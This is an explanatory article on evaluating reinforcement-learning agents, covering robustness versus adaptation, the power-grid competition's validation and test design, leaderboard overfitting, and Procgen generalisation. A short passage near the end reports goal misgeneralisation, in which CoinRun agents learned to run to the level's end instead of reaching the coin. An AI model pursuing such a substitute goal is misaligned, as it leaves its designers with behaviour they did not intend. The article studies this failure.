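With two steps, trying A gives a better average than safe play but a poorer worst case. From three steps on, trying A is better on both measures. In a long enough episode, the policy with the best worst case therefore adapts, as in Grand-Clément's example of a hidden reward.

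(The result for two steps depends on how "worst case" is defined. An agent that tosses a coin to decide between A and B on the first step has an expected return of 1.5 in both contexts, which beats safe play under the max-min objective. But it still ends up with only 1 half of the time.)

The advantage of experimenting also depends on the safe action's reward. If the safe action gave a reward of 0.95 instead of 0.6, trying A would do better than the safe action on average only in tests of at least 11 steps, and in the worst case only in tests of at least 21. An agent that already has a good robust policy therefore gains little from adapting in a short test.

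Now suppose that the first zero ends the episode. Trying A earns H in context one and nothing in context two, an average of 0.5H. Safe play earns 0.6H, so it scores higher on both measures for any H. Trying A later does not help, because each risky step still earns less on average than a safe one.

This is closer to a power grid, where a blackout ends the scenario. An agent has to learn about its energy mix without causing one. Simulating actions first, as the competition allowed, reduces this risk.

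### Randomised training with memory

If the theory is right, memory should help agents that have trained in varied conditions. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) reports that policies with memory coped with more variation in training and worked better on a real robot. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and Jin, 2021) analyses mathematically how much performance a policy loses when it moves from simulation to reality, and concludes that memory is important.

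*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) describes the best-known example, a robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's cube. Training began in a single simulated environment. Whenever the policy did well enough, the software widened the range of properties such as friction and cube size. The network had a memory, and its weights stayed fixed during testing.

In 10,000 simulated trials, the hand's first flip of the cube was the slowest, and its flips eventually took about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. Some of this improvement did not come from learning, because the cube started in a random position and was easier to handle once the hand had a good grip. To separate the two effects, the team erased the network's memory partway through. The flips slowed down, though not to the initial level, and then sped up again, which is good evidence that the policy was adapting.

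The same experiments suggest that memory can also hurt performance. When the team suddenly changed the simulated physics, the hand failed more often if they kept its memory than if they erased it. They think the policy was still acting in ways that suited the old physics. Similarly, a hand that lost the use of a joint partway through never quite performed as well as one whose joint had been broken from the start.

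On the real hand, the best policy completed a full scramble of the cube in 2 of 10 trials. It could still turn the cube when the hand was in a rubber glove or had some of its fingers tied together, although the team did not measure how well. A policy trained with hand-picked ranges never got halfway through the scramble. All the policies had memory, and the best one had trained for much longer, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of memory.

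A newer system goes further. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, trained one policy on randomly generated robots with legs or wheels, and gave it a memory of many seconds that continued after a fall. They then tested it in simulation on ten real models of robot that it had never trained on. The score is the average progress towards a goal, from 0 to 1:

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, with no practice | 0.96 |
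| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Short memory, but with a description of the robot's body | 0.78 |
| Older type of memory network (GRU), same training | 0.37 |
| Separate policy trained on each test robot | 0.99 |

Practice added little on average, but raised the score from 0.87 to 0.96 on TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles. LocoFormer could already adapt during the scored run, so the small average gain does not mean that adaptation was unimportant. As with AdA, the type of memory network made a big difference.

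The test also used rough terrain and varied the robots' physical properties more than usual. Its score therefore combines robustness to these difficulties with generalisation to new robots.

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a limit of broad training: performance drops when a load or surface lies outside the training range. Its method adapts a learned model of the robot's physics to the new conditions and uses that model to improve the policy. The paper reports competitive results on two-legged robots with loads of up to 80% of the robot's own weight, and on an oiled surface.

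### Learning to explore from blindfolded experts

Memory makes adaptation possible, but the agent must also act in ways that reveal useful information. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) tested this by training policies to imitate people instead of using reinforcement learning. People steered a robot arm to insert pegs into matching holes. Some saw the full camera image. Others saw an image in which software hid the shape of the hole, so they had to work by trial and error. Both groups always or nearly always succeeded, but the "blindfolded" people took more steps.

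Zisselman and colleagues then trained the same type of network, with memory, on each set of demonstrations. Both networks saw the full image, so they differed only in the behaviour they had learned to imitate. These are their success rates after training on two shapes:

| Shape | In training | Imitating people with full view | Imitating blindfolded people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | yes | 71% | 96% |
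| Star | yes | 67% | 96% |
| Plus | no | 20% | 100% |
| Ellipse | no | 17% | 96% |

The difference was very large on the new shapes. Longer demonstrations alone do not seem to explain such results. In a maze game, Zisselman and colleagues gave the network that imitated fully informed players enough extra demonstrations to equal the longer ones in total steps, and it still did poorly on new mazes.

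Performance also improved on the familiar shapes, which Zisselman and colleagues attribute to better handling of changes in lighting and small errors in the arm's movements. If so, the same behaviour improved both robustness to these disturbances and generalisation to new shapes. But feeling around for a hole does little harm, since a failed attempt does not end the task. The worked example suggests that the same approach would do less well where a single mistake is fatal.

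### Combining caution with adaptation

Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, tested when each approach works better, using a simple navigation task in which an agent had to get around an obstacle. When only the agent's speed was uncertain, the agent could work it out in a single step, and the adaptive method did better in the worst case. When only the obstacle's size was uncertain, the agent could learn it only by hitting the obstacle, and the robust method did better.

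Their hybrid method, SIRSA, combines the two. It starts with a range of possible contexts and narrows this range as the agent gains experience. The policy then acts cautiously with respect to whatever remains uncertain, by maximising its average return over the worst part of the range. Xie and colleagues tested it on a simulated running robot with uncertain weight, friction and joint failures, and on a robot arm inserting a peg of uncertain size. For each of 20 ranges, they sampled 50 environments and recorded the lowest and the average return:

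| Method | Runner, worst | Runner, average | Peg, worst | Peg, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust to the full training range | 2,272 | 2,717 | 43.2 | 75.1 |
| Robust to a given narrower range | 3,806 | 4,477 | 70.6 | 96.9 |
| Adaptive | 3,774 | 4,393 | 73.7 | 101.3 |
| Hybrid (SIRSA) | 4,146 | 4,872 | 83.4 | 109.5 |
| Knows the true context | 4,246 | 4,851 | 78.2 | 122.0 |

The adaptive method and the better robust method performed about equally, given how much the results varied between training runs. The hybrid beat both on each task. The adaptive method in the table is SIRSA without the cautious objective, so the gain from the third row to the fourth comes from that objective. This is some of the best evidence that robustness and adaptability are separate abilities, since an agent can have one without the other and does better with both.

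However, the robust and adaptive parts of these methods do not each correspond to one kind of test. Xie and colleagues also gave the agents starting ranges that did not contain the true context. Performance fell faster for the purely robust methods than for the adaptive method and the hybrid, which could correct the wrong assumption from experience. In this case, adaptation made the agents more robust. On a third task, with a four-legged robot, the methods did about equally well, and even an agent that knew the true context had no advantage, so the task could not measure the ability to infer the context.

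Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertain properties in their tasks were either clear after a single step or impossible to identify. So they did not test cases in which an agent has to carry out a planned series of experiments and weigh what it might learn against the risk.

Other hybrids combine robustness and adaptability differently. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) trains adaptive agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. It searches for the most difficult mix of partner types to train on, rather than weighting all types equally. The resulting agents were consistently more robust, although in some special cases the method kept them from learning parts of the game. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* leaves a trained policy unchanged and adds corrections of limited size while the policy runs.

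### What similar rankings can show

The rankings on the competition's two tracks were similar. For the seven teams on both leaderboards, the rank correlation was 0.86, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

The rankings compare teams, some of which entered different agents on the two tracks, so they don't necessarily show that the tracks measured a common ability. A team with more experience, time or computing power would tend to do well on both, even if the problems had nothing else in common. All the leading agents also used the simulation function, so skilful use of it could have helped on either track.

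The seven teams are not a representative sample either. Marot and colleagues note that, apart from the winners, mostly different teams competed on the two tracks. A team that did well on one track and badly on the other would be missing from one leaderboard, and so from the calculation.

A low correlation would not have proved that the abilities are separate, because chance largely decides the ranking when all agents are about equally good. The top three teams on the adaptability track, for example, had such close scores that a slightly different choice of weeks could have changed their order.

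If scores on the two tracks are highly correlated, a team that does well on one will probably do well on the other. To find out whether the same ability is responsible, researchers would have to run the same agents on both tests and change one thing at a time. For instance, they could erase an agent's memory at regular intervals, as OpenAI's team did with the robot hand. If the agent's score fell only with new energy mixes, it would be using its memory mainly to adapt to them. If its score also fell when the opponent attacked under a familiar mix, the two abilities would share at least a reliance on memory.

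## Why are validation and test scenarios drawn from the same distribution?

The power-grid competition scored agents on two sets of scenarios that participants never received. For ten weeks, teams could submit agents and see their scores on the validation scenarios. After the deadline, the organisers ran each team's last submission once on the test scenarios. They selected both sets by the same rules so that the validation score would be a fair forecast of the final one. Because the conditions had not changed, any drop in a team's score came from overfitting or chance. On the adaptability track, however, matching the two sets also let teams use their validation scores to tune agents towards conditions that were meant to be unfamiliar.

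### The three phases

The warm-up phase began in July 2020. Participants tried out the software, and the organisers fixed problems, added packages that teams asked for and adjusted the difficulty of the validation scenarios. They then froze the evaluation environment.

The feedback phase ran from 19 August to the end of October. Teams submitted their agents' code, which ran on the competition's server. According to CodaLab, they got back the score and survival time for every validation week, logs of the agent's behaviour and an animation of the grid. A team could therefore see which weeks had ended in a blackout. The robustness track's rules allowed 20 submissions a day and 1,000 over the whole phase.

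In the test phase, the server automatically ran each team's last submission once, on 24 weeks described on CodaLab as "different but similar". Only this score counted towards the main prizes. According to Serré and colleagues, the 2022 edition used the same three phases.

Marot and colleagues write that the validation and test sets came from the same statistical distribution, but the organisers picked the weeks by hand instead of sampling them at random. Marot's slides in *Learning to Run a Power Network in a sustainable world* (2020) show how they chose a smaller set of ten scenarios. An agent could complete two of them by doing nothing. In six, the passive agent failed but the organisers' baselines succeeded, and in the last two the expert baselines failed as well. Two sets chosen with the same mix of difficulty are probably more alike than two random samples would be.

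Validation scores could mislead teams if the validation and test scenarios came from different distributions. For example, if the validation weeks were all in summer and the test weeks all in winter, a team might choose an agent that does well on a lightly loaded grid but fails when demand is high.

### How choosing the best agent inflates its score

Even when validation and test scenarios are drawn from the same distribution, the agent with the best validation score will usually do worse on the test, as in the experiment by Whiteson and colleagues, because its validation score is partly luck.

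To see how large this effect can be, assume that an agent's scores vary from week to week with a standard deviation of 40 points. This is the standard deviation of an agent that scores 80 in half of its weeks and 0 in the other half. The average over 24 weeks then has a standard error of

40 / √24 ≈ 8.2 points

An agent with a true average of 40 would score between about 32 and 48 two thirds of the time.

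Suppose a team has 20 agents, each with a true average of 40, and scores each one on its own random set of 24 weeks. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring agent will therefore score about 55, which is 1.87 × 8.2 ≈ 15 points above its true average. On the test weeks its expected score is 40 again, so it falls by about 15 points even though it has not memorised anything.

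The inflation keeps growing with the number of agents, but more and more slowly:

| Equally good agents to choose from | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 15.2 |
| 100 | 20.5 |
| 1,000 | 26.5 |

These figures are based on assumptions, none of which is quite true in a competition: that the agents are equally good, that their errors are independent and roughly normal, and that nobody changes an agent after seeing its score.

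If the agents differ in ability, some of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true averages also have a standard deviation of 8.2 points. The best of 20 agents will then beat the average agent by about 22 points in validation, and on average by half that on new weeks. Choosing by validation score is still worthwhile, but the winning score tends to overestimate the agent's ability.

The assumption of independent errors matters more, because every agent in the competition faced the same validation weeks. A week that is easy for one agent is often easy for the others, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If every pair of agents' scores has correlation ρ across weeks, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.8, which seems plausible for versions of the same agent, the best of 20 looks 6.8 points too good instead of 15.2.

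Sharing scenarios also makes comparisons between agents more precise. The difference between two agents' averages has a standard error of 11.5 points if each runs on its own weeks, but 5.2 points if they share weeks and their scores have a correlation of 0.8. On that assumption, the winner's 12-point lead on the robustness track is more than two standard errors. Sharing does not make any single score more accurate, though. If the 24 weeks happen to be easy, every agent's score is too high, and comparing the agents will not reveal it.

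Blum and Hardt (*The Ladder*, 2015) found this pattern in a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. When they repeatedly split the test data at random, the scores of the top 50 submissions mostly rose and fell together, so they compared submissions photo by photo. Even with this method and 8,400 photos, only two of the nine runners-up differed significantly from the top submission after a correction for the number of comparisons.

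Reinforcement learning produces more candidates to choose from, because training the same method with a different random seed gives a different agent. Four combinations of settings with five seeds each already make 20 agents. Keeping the best seed is legitimate in a competition that tests the trained agent, but it is misleading as evidence about the method, because someone who trains it again should expect an ordinary result. In the Gridworld comparison by Wibowo and colleagues, results varied widely over five runs, which shows how much the best result can depend on luck. It is fairer to choose the settings on validation scenarios, train again with new seeds, and report all of those runs on the test scenarios.

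### One team's ten-point fall

Teams had many chances for such selection during the feedback phase. Marot and colleagues count more than 2,700 submissions, compared with 200 to 300 in the 2019 competition and 700 to 800 in the one held earlier in 2020. That is an average of about 42 for each of the 64 teams on the leaderboards. If a team's 42 agents had been equally good and their scores independent, the best score would have been about 18 points too high.

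Marot and colleagues report that the best teams, except UN_aiGridOp, kept the same order and had similar scores on the validation and test scenarios. UN_aiGridOp, which had won a prize for sharing its code during the feedback phase, lost 10 points on the test. The organisers attribute the drop to overfitting and cite it as a reason for having separate validation and test sets.

A loss of 10 points is not much evidence by itself. A drop from 80 to 20 in four of the 24 weeks is enough to cause it. With the assumed standard deviation of 40, an agent that nobody had selected or tuned would lose at least 10 points from one random set of 24 weeks to another about one time in five.

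The other teams faced the same change of scenarios without a similar fall, so the test weeks cannot have been much harder for everyone. This makes overfitting more plausible, but UN_aiGridOp's agent may still have been unlucky with a few weeks. The organisers could have checked by running the team's earlier submissions on the test weeks. If an earlier version scored lower in validation but just as well on the test, the later changes probably helped only on the validation weeks.

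The stable scores also suggest that the calculation above is too pessimistic for this competition. With independent sets of weeks and a standard deviation of 40, a typical agent's score would change by about 9 points. The careful matching of the two sets may have reduced this change, or the leading agents' scores may have varied less from week to week. When Omnes and colleagues reran the top three robustness agents for their own study, the scores differed from the final leaderboard by only 1.8, 5.5 and 0.4 points, and the order was the same.

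### How much harm does repeated testing do?

The calculation for 20 agents assumed that the team built all of them before seeing any scores. In practice, teams look at the results, change something and try again, which can inflate scores much more. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), using data that contained no pattern. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a simulated coin toss. No method can predict such labels with more than 50% accuracy.

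An imaginary analyst then followed a common procedure. The analyst found the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in the training and held-out sets, kept the 500 with the strongest correlations in training, and predicted each label by a vote among them. This classifier was right more than 63% of the time on the held-out examples, but only about half the time on fresh data. The analyst had used the held-out examples to choose the attributes, so accuracy on those examples was no longer a fair measure of the classifier.

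Dwork and colleagues propose a program called Thresholdout, which the analyst uses to check classifiers against the held-out data. For each classifier, it compares the accuracy on the training and held-out sets. It returns the training accuracy if the two are close, and otherwise the held-out accuracy with random noise added. The analyst learns very little about the held-out examples and so can hardly overfit to them. In the experiment, this prevented the false result, and the analyst could still find a good classifier when 20 of the attributes really were related to the label.

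Blum and Hardt designed a similar safeguard for competitions. Their leaderboard, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With k submissions and n test examples, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), so it grows very slowly as submissions increase. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt showed this with an attack in which a participant submits random answers, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote, which produces a high leaderboard score but does no better than chance on other data.

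Real participants seem to overfit far less. Kaggle usually splits its test data into a public part, used for scores during the competition, and a private part, used to decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. In the most popular competitions scored by accuracy, the best submissions typically lost less than one percentage point, if anything, even with up to 35,000 submissions per competition. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, a 2025 position paper, calls the general absence of such overfitting deeply surprising.

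There are exceptions. In a competition to detect signs of the Higgs boson, described in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth after tuning its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows several competitions with large gaps between public and private scores and warns that teams can easily overfit to a public leaderboard. But the paper picked some of these competitions because their gaps were the largest, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

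One reason for the good results may be that participants use the leaderboard sparingly. Blum and Hardt point out that a team that checks only whether its latest version clearly beats its previous best is in effect following the Ladder's rule. Another reason may be that competing models tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) proves that such similarity reduces overfitting, for much the same reason that shared scenarios reduced the inflation in the example with 20 agents.

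Applying the Kaggle results directly to the power-grid competition would be risky because its test sets were much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting, and most of their exceptions had small test sets or public and private parts that were not random samples of the same data. The 24 weeks contain 48,384 time steps, but these are far from independent, because a blackout early in a week decides the score for the rest of that week. Similarly, one of the exceptions had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues also leave open whether their findings hold for CodaLab, which hosted the power-grid competition.

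The safeguards would not have helped much either. The error bound that Thresholdout guarantees shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, which is about 0.2 for n = 24. On a scale from −100 to 100, that is 40 points before counting the constants in the formula. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can itself cause severe overfitting when the sample is small. For a test with few scenarios, the only dependable protection is a second set that nobody has used.

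Repeated scoring can lead to overfitting even when the test data is hidden. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition on visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The power-grid competition avoided this risk by running each team's final agent on the test weeks only once.

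### When teams can tune to the new conditions

On the adaptability track, the energy mix changed between training and validation but not between validation and test. The organisers' description implies that the validation weeks used the same undisclosed mixes as the test weeks. If so, the agents had been running on those mixes since August.

Teams could not train on the validation weeks, but they could learn from the scores. Suppose a team has two versions of an agent, one of which copes better with a lot of wind power. If the hidden mixes contain a lot of wind, that version will tend to score higher, and the team will keep it. After dozens of such choices, the agent may suit the hidden mixes quite well, even if the team does not know what they are.

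The test cannot detect this, because the improvement is real. An agent that has merely adjusted to the 24 validation weeks will do worse on new weeks. An agent that has adjusted to the hidden mixes will do just as well on new weeks with the same mixes, and worse only if the mixes change again. Here are two invented agents:

| Agent | First validation score | Last validation score | Test, same hidden mixes | Other new mixes |
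|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the hidden mixes | 35 | 50 | 49 | 36 |
| Good on any mix | 49 | 50 | 49 | 48 |

The competition would rank these two agents equally, although only the second one copes well with mixes that nobody has tuned it for.

This was within the rules, and it was fair because every team received the same kind of feedback. It also resembles how a grid operator might work, since operators can often predict next year's energy mix and adjust their software in advance. But it weakens the claim that the agents were tested on unseen conditions. Although the learning algorithm had not seen the mixes, they were already part of the wider process that produced the agent, which includes the developers and the leaderboard.

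It is unclear how much this affected the scores. The top teams on the adaptability track reached their best scores by about 8 October and then stopped improving, so further feedback did not help them much. But by then they had received seven weeks of it. Random variation also limits what a team can learn from a leaderboard, because an improvement of two or three points is hard to distinguish from luck.

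### Choosing a model when conditions will change

Researchers in image recognition face the same problem when they train a classifier on some types of image and test it on another. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compare three ways of choosing a model's settings in this situation. They call each type of image a domain. In the power-grid competition, each energy mix would be a domain:

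| Where the validation data come from | What this assumes | Power-grid equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back data from the training domains | The test domain is similar to the training domains | New weeks with the five disclosed mixes |
| Each training domain in turn, with a model trained on the others | All domains come from one wider distribution | Train on four disclosed mixes, validate on the fifth, and repeat for each mix |
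| The test domain itself | Developers have access to the test domain | Hidden weeks with the test mixes |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the last of these an oracle, and do not consider it a valid benchmarking method, because it requires access to the conditions that are supposed to be new. When they use it for comparison, they check each algorithm's validation score only 20 times, once for each combination of settings, and do not use the score to decide when to stop training. They also ask researchers to label such results clearly. The adaptability track's feedback phase was much like this oracle. If it had the same limits as the robustness track, teams could check their scores up to 1,000 times.

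Validating on familiar domains instead can favour models that rely on patterns found only there. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that versions of a model with high accuracy on such data often did badly on the shifted test set. Leaving out one training domain at a time for validation is closer to the real task, but with five energy mixes it would require five training runs for every combination of settings, plus a final run on all five mixes. It also works only if the test mix differs from the training mixes in roughly the way they differ from each other.

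Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no validation method is automatically right when conditions change, so anyone who proposes an algorithm should also specify how to choose its settings. Otherwise, differences in tuning can easily be mistaken for differences between algorithms. They trained 45,900 networks, tuning every algorithm in the same way, and found that ordinary training on all the domains together did as well as methods designed for new domains. On one set of images, it reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best published result, though some of this improvement may come from their use of larger networks.

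### Testing on a further shift

The organisers could have reserved some energy mixes for the final test. Tuning an agent to the validation mixes would then have helped a team little, unless the improvement carried over to other mixes. But a drop in score on the final test would have been hard to interpret, because it could have come from overfitting, chance, the agent's trouble with the new mixes, or mixes that were harder for every agent. Validation scores would also have been a less reliable guide for teams choosing their best agent.

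| Validation weeks | Test weeks | Advantage | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mixes | The same hidden mixes | Validation is a fair guide, and a fall means overfitting or chance | It cannot detect tuning to the hidden mixes |
| Disclosed mixes | Hidden mixes | The test mixes are new to the developers too | Validation may favour the wrong agent, and a fall has several possible causes |
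| Some hidden mixes | Other hidden mixes | It tests whether tuning for one change helps with another | A fall has several possible causes, and the result depends on which mixes the organisers keep back |

A better solution is to run the final agent on two test sets, one that matches the validation weeks and one with further mixes. Suppose an agent scores 50 in validation, 45 on the matched test and 25 on the further mixes. The 5-point drop reflects overfitting and chance, and the further 20-point drop reflects the change of mix as well as chance. With only the further mixes, the organisers would see a 25-point drop and could not tell how much of it came from the change of mix. To find out whether the further mixes are just harder, they would also need to run an agent trained on them.

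This design needs many more scenarios. Suppose the organisers had divided the existing 24 test weeks into two sets of 12. Again assuming a standard deviation of 40 and independent weeks, the difference between an agent's two scores would have had a standard error of about 16 points, so the 20-point drop in the example could easily be chance. With 400 weeks in each set, the standard error would be less than 3 points. At the competition's limit of 30 minutes for 24 weeks, each set would take up to eight hours and 20 minutes per agent. That is too slow for a leaderboard that teams use every day, but each team's final agent has to run only once.

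## What does a good score on held-out scenarios show about generalisation?

A score on held-out scenarios estimates how well an agent would do on further scenarios from the same generator, selected in the same way. Baidu's agent, for example, scored 59.26 on the robustness track. If the organisers generated more weeks for the same grid and opponent and picked 24 by the same rules, the agent should score about 59 again, apart from sampling error and any overfitting to the leaderboard.

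People usually want to know something broader, such as whether the agent could cope with more wind power or run a real grid. Each broader claim needs its own test:

| Claim about the agent | Test that would support it | In the 2020 competition? |
|---|---|---|
| It will do as well on more weeks like these | New weeks, selected in the same way | Yes, on both tracks |
| It can handle other values of a familiar factor | Values between those in training | Yes, the 17%, 22% and 27% energy mixes |
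| It can handle values beyond the training range | Values outside that range | Barely, the 32% mix |
| It can handle other kinds of change | A separate test for each kind | No |
| It can handle several changes at once | Scenarios that combine them | No |
| It works on a real grid | Trials on a real grid | No |

Even the first claim depends on how the organisers picked the weeks. Hand-picking can make a test better for comparing agents, because the organisers can leave out weeks that every agent completes, which show no differences between them. But as with the easy and hard pendulums, the average score depends on the mix of difficulty, so it doesn't predict how an agent would perform in an ordinary year.

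### Procgen and the number of levels

Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games, is the best-known benchmark that tests agents on new levels from the generator that made their training levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, designed it partly because an earlier benchmark, based on the game Sonic the Hedgehog, had so few training levels that agents struggled to generalise and progress was hard to measure. A program creates each Procgen level from a random seed, which determines the layout, the graphics, and where and when objects appear.

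In the standard test, an agent trains on 200 levels of a game in easy mode, or 500 in hard mode, and is then scored on the full distribution of levels without further training. To see how the number of levels affects generalisation, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also improved the training score. Cobbe and colleagues think the easier levels helped agents learn to handle the harder ones.

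The size of the gap in a Procgen result therefore depends on how many training levels the designers chose. They chose 500 because generalisation was just beginning to appear around that number. With 100 levels the same method would look worse, and with 100,000 it might show no gap.

Another experiment trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, in which an agent reached the next level only by completing the current one. The agents became competent on the first several levels in most games, but a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

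### What generated levels leave out

Kirk and colleagues criticise benchmarks that generate levels from random seeds alone. A seed is only a number, so a researcher cannot use it to request a level with more enemies but the same layout. The only meaningful choice is how many levels to use in training. If an agent fails on new levels, researchers cannot tell from the score whether the layout, the graphics or the enemies caused the failure. By contrast, Mesbah and Wu could trace prediction errors in their grid world to the use of map coordinates, because they varied what the model observed.

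Other researchers have run into the same limit. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) describes Procgen's level generation as "both uncontrollable and unobservable" and uses a simpler grid world for its experiments. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *C-Procgen*, point out that some levels in easy mode are harder than some in hard mode. Their version of Procgen lets researchers set more than 200 parameters across the 16 games, such as the agent's speed or the size of a maze. But Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it has no standard evaluation protocol, so studies that choose different settings may be hard to compare.

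Held-out levels can also fail to reveal a serious failure if the generator never varies something important. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and reach a coin, which is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers moved the coin to random places, agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They could still avoid enemies, but they had learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Testing on more levels from the original generator would not have revealed this, because both goals lead to the same place in all of them.

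*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels "distinguishing" if they separate the intended goal from such a substitute. In its experiments, agents that failed on these levels performed capably on the others and collected much of the reward they would have earned if the substitute had been the real goal.

### The case for generated levels

There are still good reasons to use generated levels. Cobbe and colleagues argue that an agent can master a Procgen game only by coping with everything the generator varies, which is harder and more relevant than memorising a few levels. Unlike tests on changed conditions, seed-based tests also draw training and test levels from the same distribution, so a large gap between training and test scores is unlikely to mean that the test levels were simply harder. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning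 Benchmarks* (2021), a report on a Procgen competition held at NeurIPS 2020, defends the benchmark along these lines. It counts generalisation across a distribution of tasks as "true generalization", but not coping with a shift to a different domain.

That seems too strong, since an agent that fails as soon as the coin moves has not generalised in a sense that most people would care about. But the two kinds of test measure different things, and a benchmark can include both. Kirk and colleagues accept that some random generation is necessary to get enough variety. They recommend combining it with factors that researchers can control, as in Obstacle Tower, a 3D game with generated floor layouts and adjustable graphics. The power-grid competition's adaptability track also had this structure, with many generated weeks and one factor, the energy mix, that the organisers set.

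### Inside and outside the training range

When researchers control a factor, they can test values inside and outside the training range separately, as Packer and colleagues did with their six tasks. In their test outside the range, all the physical properties that vary take unfamiliar values at once. In the pendulum task, for example, both the length and the mass fall outside the training range. The test therefore cannot show whether an agent would cope with a new length if the mass stayed familiar.

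These are the average success rates of three methods:

| Method | Same fixed environment | New draws from the training range | Outside the training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| EPOpt-PPO | 85% | 85% | 59% |

A2C and PPO look equally good in a fixed environment, but A2C is ahead by about 15 points outside the training conditions. EPOpt-PPO, which trains on the worst-scoring episodes, is the best of the three in the first two columns but not in the last. (Its lead over PPO came entirely from the tasks with continuous actions, and its last figure varied by about six points between runs, so A2C's advantage there is uncertain.)

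The last column also measures more than extrapolation. It is the geometric mean of three success rates, two of which come from agents that trained in a single fixed environment. Only the third comes from agents that trained on a range of values and then faced values beyond it. Success rates of 60%, 20% and 60% give a score of 42%, and a single zero gives a score of zero.

More recent work often reports results within and outside the training range separately. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) draws 20 contexts for training, 20 for testing within the training range and 20 for testing outside it. It reports one average return for each set, with ten episodes per context, so readers can see where performance drops.

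Some of its tasks include a factor that reverses the effect of the agent's actions. This factor has only two values, normal and reversed, and each calls for a different way of controlling the system. Good results at intermediate values of friction or mass would therefore not be evidence that an agent could handle a reversed motor. Kirk and colleagues similarly expect interpolation to be easiest for factors with a natural order, such as weight or the number of objects. They consider the hardest case to be a new value of a factor with no order, such as a type of object that never appeared in training.

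Some researchers see no reason to expect standard methods to generalise correctly to values that never appeared in training. This may be too pessimistic when training includes at least some variation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins placed at random in the rightmost 20% of each level. An agent trained on these levels could collect coins anywhere, even though most of the positions were outside its training range. A little variation was apparently enough to teach it to pursue the coin rather than the end of the level.

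### How to read the failures on the 32% energy mix

There were seven weeks on the adaptability track that no agent completed, but Marot and colleagues judged three of those weeks infeasible. The other four all appear to have had the 32% mix, the only one beyond the training range. So each feasible week inside the range was completed by at least one agent, and the four that no agent completed were just outside it, which looks very much like a failure to extrapolate.

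But in all of these weeks the grid had trouble carrying renewable electricity away from one substation, which would have made them hard even for an agent trained on the 32% mix. The mix was also only two percentage points outside the range, so it would be a little surprising if newness alone mattered so much.

To separate the two explanations, the organisers could have trained a second agent on the 32% mix and run both agents on the same weeks. Here are two invented results:

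| | Agent trained on 10% to 30% | Agent trained on 32% | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 30 | 60 | The first agent generalises poorly to the new mix |
| Result B | 30 | 32 | The weeks are hard even with the right training |

Result B would still not show whether the weeks were hard or impossible. The organisers can't tell because they don't know the best achievable score. Marot and colleagues write that finding the optimal response is almost impossible because there are so many combinations of actions. A week is certainly feasible if some agent has completed it, but a better agent might also complete a week that none has completed so far.

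This also makes the overall score harder to interpret. The winning agent on the adaptability track scored 51.06, or 64% of the practical maximum of 80. If the three apparently infeasible weeks could earn no points, the maximum would fall to 70, and the winner would have reached 73% of it. This is less of a problem for Procgen, whose designers believe that more than 99% of the levels in each game are solvable.

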